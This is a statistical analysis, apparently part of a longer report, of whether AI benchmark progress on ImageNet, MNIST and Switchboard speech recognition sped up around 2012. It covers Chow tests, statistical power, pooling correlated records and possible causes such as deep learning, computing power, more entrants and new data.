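| Results before 2012 | Slope change detectable with 80% power | Yearly fall in error needed after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 59% |
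| 3 | 0.39 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 25% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 19% |

The error fell by about 34% a year after 2012, so four earlier results would probably have been enough. Most of the benefit of adding earlier results comes from the first five. After that, most of the uncertainty comes from the six later results.

An older image contest would therefore be a better source of data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* notes that a similar contest, PASCAL VOC, ran from 2005. With one result a year, it could supply seven results from before 2012, if its tasks stayed comparable.

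MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, is much older still, but by 2012 it had almost no room left for progress. *Classification datasets results* lists 50 published MNIST results, with a best error of 0.23% from 2012, 0.21% from 2013, and nothing better from 2014 or 2015. The test set has 10,000 digits, so the 2013 result misclassified only two fewer digits than the 2012 one. At 23 errors, chance alone gives the log error a standard deviation of about 0.2, more than the whole scatter of the ImageNet winners. MNIST results from after 2012 can therefore hardly show a speed-up, even if the underlying technology did improve faster.

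### Speech recognition

The Switchboard benchmark consists of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. Its score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Results go back to the mid-1990s, though later papers recall only a few from before neural networks:

| Year | Word error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | Best system in the April evaluation |
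| 1997 | 35.1% | Best listed system, on a different test set |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM |
| 2016 | 6.6% | Next milestone (year approximate) |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Microsoft |
| 2017 | 5.5% | IBM |
| 2022 | 4.3% | Best published result by then |

The first two values come from the speech research group ISIP. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) repeats the 43% and adds the values for 2000 and 2015. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) lists the later milestones and reports the 5.5%. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) dates the 5.8% to 2016, and the 4.3% comes from *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

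With a break in 2012, a two-line Chow test on the log scale gives an F of 3.4, below the same critical value of 6.94. The estimated slope change is −0.09 a year, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.01. So the best estimate is that progress slowed, with the yearly fall in the error rate dropping from 15% to 7%. The test had 80% power to detect a change of 0.14 a year in either direction.

This does not show that deep learning slowed speech recognition, because the sign of the slope change depends on a single result, from 2022. Without that result, the slope change is +0.02 a year, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.23, and the detectable change doubles to 0.27.

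The larger weakness is the lack of results between 2000 and 2015. According to the IBM paper from 2015, several groups could by then easily reach 12–14% with deep networks and fairly simple systems. Saon and colleagues recall error rates of 14% "just a few years ago". Neither source dates these results precisely enough to include them in a regression. But if the lowest error rate was near 14% in about 2011, it had fallen by only about 3% a year since 2000. Progress would then have been fast in the late 1990s, slow in the 2000s, fast again in the middle of the 2010s and slow after 2017. A model with a single break can't describe this pattern, and eight results are too few to support a model with three breaks.

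The gap also prevents the test from distinguishing between break dates within it. Any date after the 2000 result and up to the 2015 one puts the same three results before the break and the same five after it, so F is always 3.4. 2012 is probably the wrong year for speech, but the test can't show this. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, who put the turning point for speech "a few years earlier" than the one for vision. Two graduate students in Toronto had built a better speech recogniser with deep learning by 2009, and company laboratories switched to deep learning over the next few years.

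The scores are also open to doubt. Saon and colleagues note that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, and that their models are very good at memorising speech patterns from training. On CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives, their system's error rate was 10.3%, almost twice as high as on Switchboard. If neural networks benefit more from familiar voices than older systems did, the Switchboard record exaggerates how much they improved speech recognition in general.

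### A comparison that deep learning reached late

A benchmark on which neural networks were adopted much later can help separate the effect of deep learning from the effects of more general causes. Computer chess is a good candidate because the strongest programs relied on hand-written rules for judging positions until the late 2010s. If chess programs also started improving faster in 2012, the cause was probably something other than deep learning.

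Chess ratings and log errors have different units, so the analyst would divide each record's new slope by its old one. If progress sped up by a factor of 2 on an image benchmark and 1.1 in chess, a ratio of about 1.8 would be left to attribute to deep learning. This comparison has less statistical power than a test on one record, because if both records are equally noisy, the difference between their bends has a standard error 1.4 times that of a single bend.

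A steady chess trend would not rule out more computing power as the cause of the speed-up in vision. Chess programs of that period ran on ordinary processors, while AlexNet's designers trained it on graphics chips. Cheaper graphics chips could therefore have transformed vision without affecting chess.

### Published tests

No published break test seems to cover ImageNet, Switchboard or a similar record that spans 2012. The closest work is AI Impacts' case study of AlexNet, which looked for jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. AlexNet fell short of that threshold on every scale. But a jump of three to six years would still be a big event, and the study did not measure how often such jumps happen by chance.

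*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested for a change of pace, but only at dates after 2012. It estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation that a language model needs, and let the rate change at the start of a chosen year. The median estimate was faster after every cut-off from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper finds no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and says its analysis has too little power to rule out a smaller one. A claim of a break in 2017 would also need a statistical correction for having picked that year from five cut-offs.

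### Pooling several records

When one record is too short, several can be combined. Suppose k records all have the same true bend, and each gives an estimate of it with standard error s. If their errors are independent, the average of the estimates has a standard error of s/√k.

The benchmark in the earlier example had ten results over ten years, a σ of 0.2 and an error rate falling by 10% a year. Its record alone would reveal a doubling of the rate of progress only 18% of the time, but six such records together would reveal it about 83% of the time.

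But the errors of different benchmarks are rarely independent. He and colleagues' residual networks took first place in 2015 in ImageNet's classification, localisation and detection tasks, and also in detection and segmentation on COCO, another image benchmark. One good idea produced five winning results, so a regression that treats them as five separate pieces of luck exaggerates the evidence. If the errors of any two records have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average is

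(s/√k) × √(1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, this approaches s√r instead of zero. For the same doubling, the power is roughly:

| Correlation between records | 1 record | 6 records | 20 records | Unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 83% | over 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 66% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 44% | 55% | 60% |

With a correlation of 0.3, no number of image benchmarks would raise the power to 80%. Adding a few records from fields that share fewer methods makes more sense.

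(The table assumes that the analyst knows r and corrects for it.)

Pooling also makes selection bias worse. People remember the benchmarks that deep learning won, and those tend to be the ones whose curves bent upward. Suppose no benchmark's trend really changed, but only those with an upward estimated bend became famous. The average estimate among the famous ones would be 0.8 standard errors above zero. That would matter little for one record, but averaged over twenty records it gives a t of about 3.6, which looks like strong evidence of a speed-up. The benchmarks should therefore be chosen by a rule that ignores the shape of their curves, such as including every benchmark with at least five results before 2012.

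Ott and colleagues' maps of the field suggest that this choice would matter. Image classification shows continuous progress earlier than most other tasks, because it was among the first areas where deep learning did well. Across computer vision as a whole, patterns of progress vary too much for one simple description.

The choice of weights can even determine whether a pooled estimate shows a slowdown or a speed-up. A standard pooled estimate weights each record by the inverse of its squared standard error. For the two records above, this gives Switchboard 97% of the weight and produces a slowdown of 0.08 a year. A plain average gives a speed-up of 0.12 a year, with a standard error of 0.11. Switchboard gets its large weight only because its few results span 27 years, and the formula does not account for the missing decade in the middle.

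### Tests for a common break

Averaging uses a date the analyst has chosen for each record, but econometricians have also developed methods that estimate one break date from several series together. Casini and Perron describe one such method, a 1998 sup-Wald test by Jushan Bai and colleagues. It tests for a single date at which all the series change, and works with trends. A more general method by Zhongjun Qu and Perron allows several breaks and lets the analyst specify which series and which coefficients change.

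Using several records can improve the dating of a break more than it improves the power to detect one. Suppose the levels of k independent, equally noisy series jump by the same amount on the same date. Together they date the break as precisely as one series with a jump √k times as large, so the width of the interval for the date is divided by k. With one record and a jump of σ, the 95% interval extended eleven results each way. With ten independent records, it would extend about one result each way. The gain is smaller for a bend, because the standard error of the date is divided only by √k.

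All of this assumes that the records share a break date. Deep learning reached speech before vision, and it didn't reach all of vision at once. The winning localisation error on ImageNet fell by about a fifth in 2012, from 42.5% to 34.2%, and then by almost two thirds in 2015, from about 25% to 9%. A search for one common date could pick a year between the true dates in which no break occurred.

Casini and Perron describe two ways to deal with this. Tatsushi Oka and Perron's test has a common break date as its null hypothesis. Qu and Perron's method also covers "locally ordered" breaks, which happen close together in an order known beforehand, such as speech first and vision second. As usual with short records, failing to reject the null in Oka and Perron's test is only weak evidence for a common date.

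The methods also assume that the series have observations on the same dates, but state-of-the-art records usually don't. The methods need an estimate of how the errors of different series move together, which takes a lot of data. Twelve annual results leave eight degrees of freedom after fitting two lines. With more than eight benchmarks, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the calculation can't be completed.

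Ho and colleagues' capability index avoids the problem of dates by making a stronger assumption, that every benchmark measures the same underlying capability. Any break therefore has to affect all the benchmarks at once. That may be reasonable for language models that are each tested on dozens of benchmarks, but it is much less reasonable for 2012, when labelling photographs and transcribing telephone calls required separate programs.

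For records from around 2012, a simpler procedure seems better. The analyst takes a date for each field from its history, estimates the bend in each record at that date, and averages the bends within each group of benchmarks that share methods. The spread between the group averages gives the standard error. This allows for correlation within a group and for bends of different sizes, but the confidence interval will be wide if there are only a handful of groups.

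### Four explanations for a break in 2012

If a well-chosen set of records did show a clear break in 2012, the cause could be the new method, more computing power, more entrants or new datasets. The date alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence from the ImageNet contest can rule out some of their simpler versions.

More entrants can't explain much of the 2012 jump. The contest received 29 entries that year, more than the 15 of 2011 but fewer than the 35 of 2010. Growth in entries after 2012 may have helped a little. In the 2013 classification task, log error had a standard deviation of about 0.27 between teams, leaving out one team with an error of 82%. If all entries were independent draws with that spread, going from 29 entries in 2012 to 172 in 2016 would lower the expected best log error by about 0.18. That is roughly a tenth of the total improvement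 over those years, and probably an overestimate, because the counts cover all of the contest's tasks and many entries are variants of one system. The growth was also partly a result of the break, since many teams joined after AlexNet had shown what was possible.

New data explains the timing of deep learning better than it explains the shape of this record. ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the contest offered about 1.2 million training images from the start, so the size of the dataset didn't change in 2012. The object classes changed that year, but the test doesn't seem to have become much easier, since the runner-up's error of 26.2% was slightly worse than the previous winner's. AlexNet's team also entered a version trained on additional images, which lowered its error from 16.4% to 15.3%. That gain is small compared with the ten points between AlexNet and the runner-up.

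On other benchmarks, though, a gain from new data can easily be mistaken for a gain from a better method. ImageNet's detection task, where programs must also locate each object in the picture, received a much larger training set in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues separated the two effects by training an old system on the new data. A University of Amsterdam system scored 22.6% in 2013, on a measure where higher is better. The same system reached 26.3% with the 2014 data, and the Amsterdam team's improved method raised that to 32.0%. The data therefore contributed 3.7 points and the method 5.7, but a break test on the scores could not have separated the two.

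Computing power is the hardest to separate from the method. Graphics chips alone were not enough, because the team that won the 2011 localisation task had already used one to train an older kind of classifier, and its results did not stand out as AlexNet's did. But AlexNet had 60 million parameters, and its designers relied on an efficient graphics-chip program to train it. Russakovsky and colleagues credit the training data, the algorithms and the chips together.

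A break in a benchmark record can't show whether the cause was a new method that needed cheap computing or an old method that cheap computing made effective. Experiments could help distinguish these explanations by training AlexNet with the computing power available in 2006 and the 2011 winner's method with that of 2012, then scoring both on the same images.
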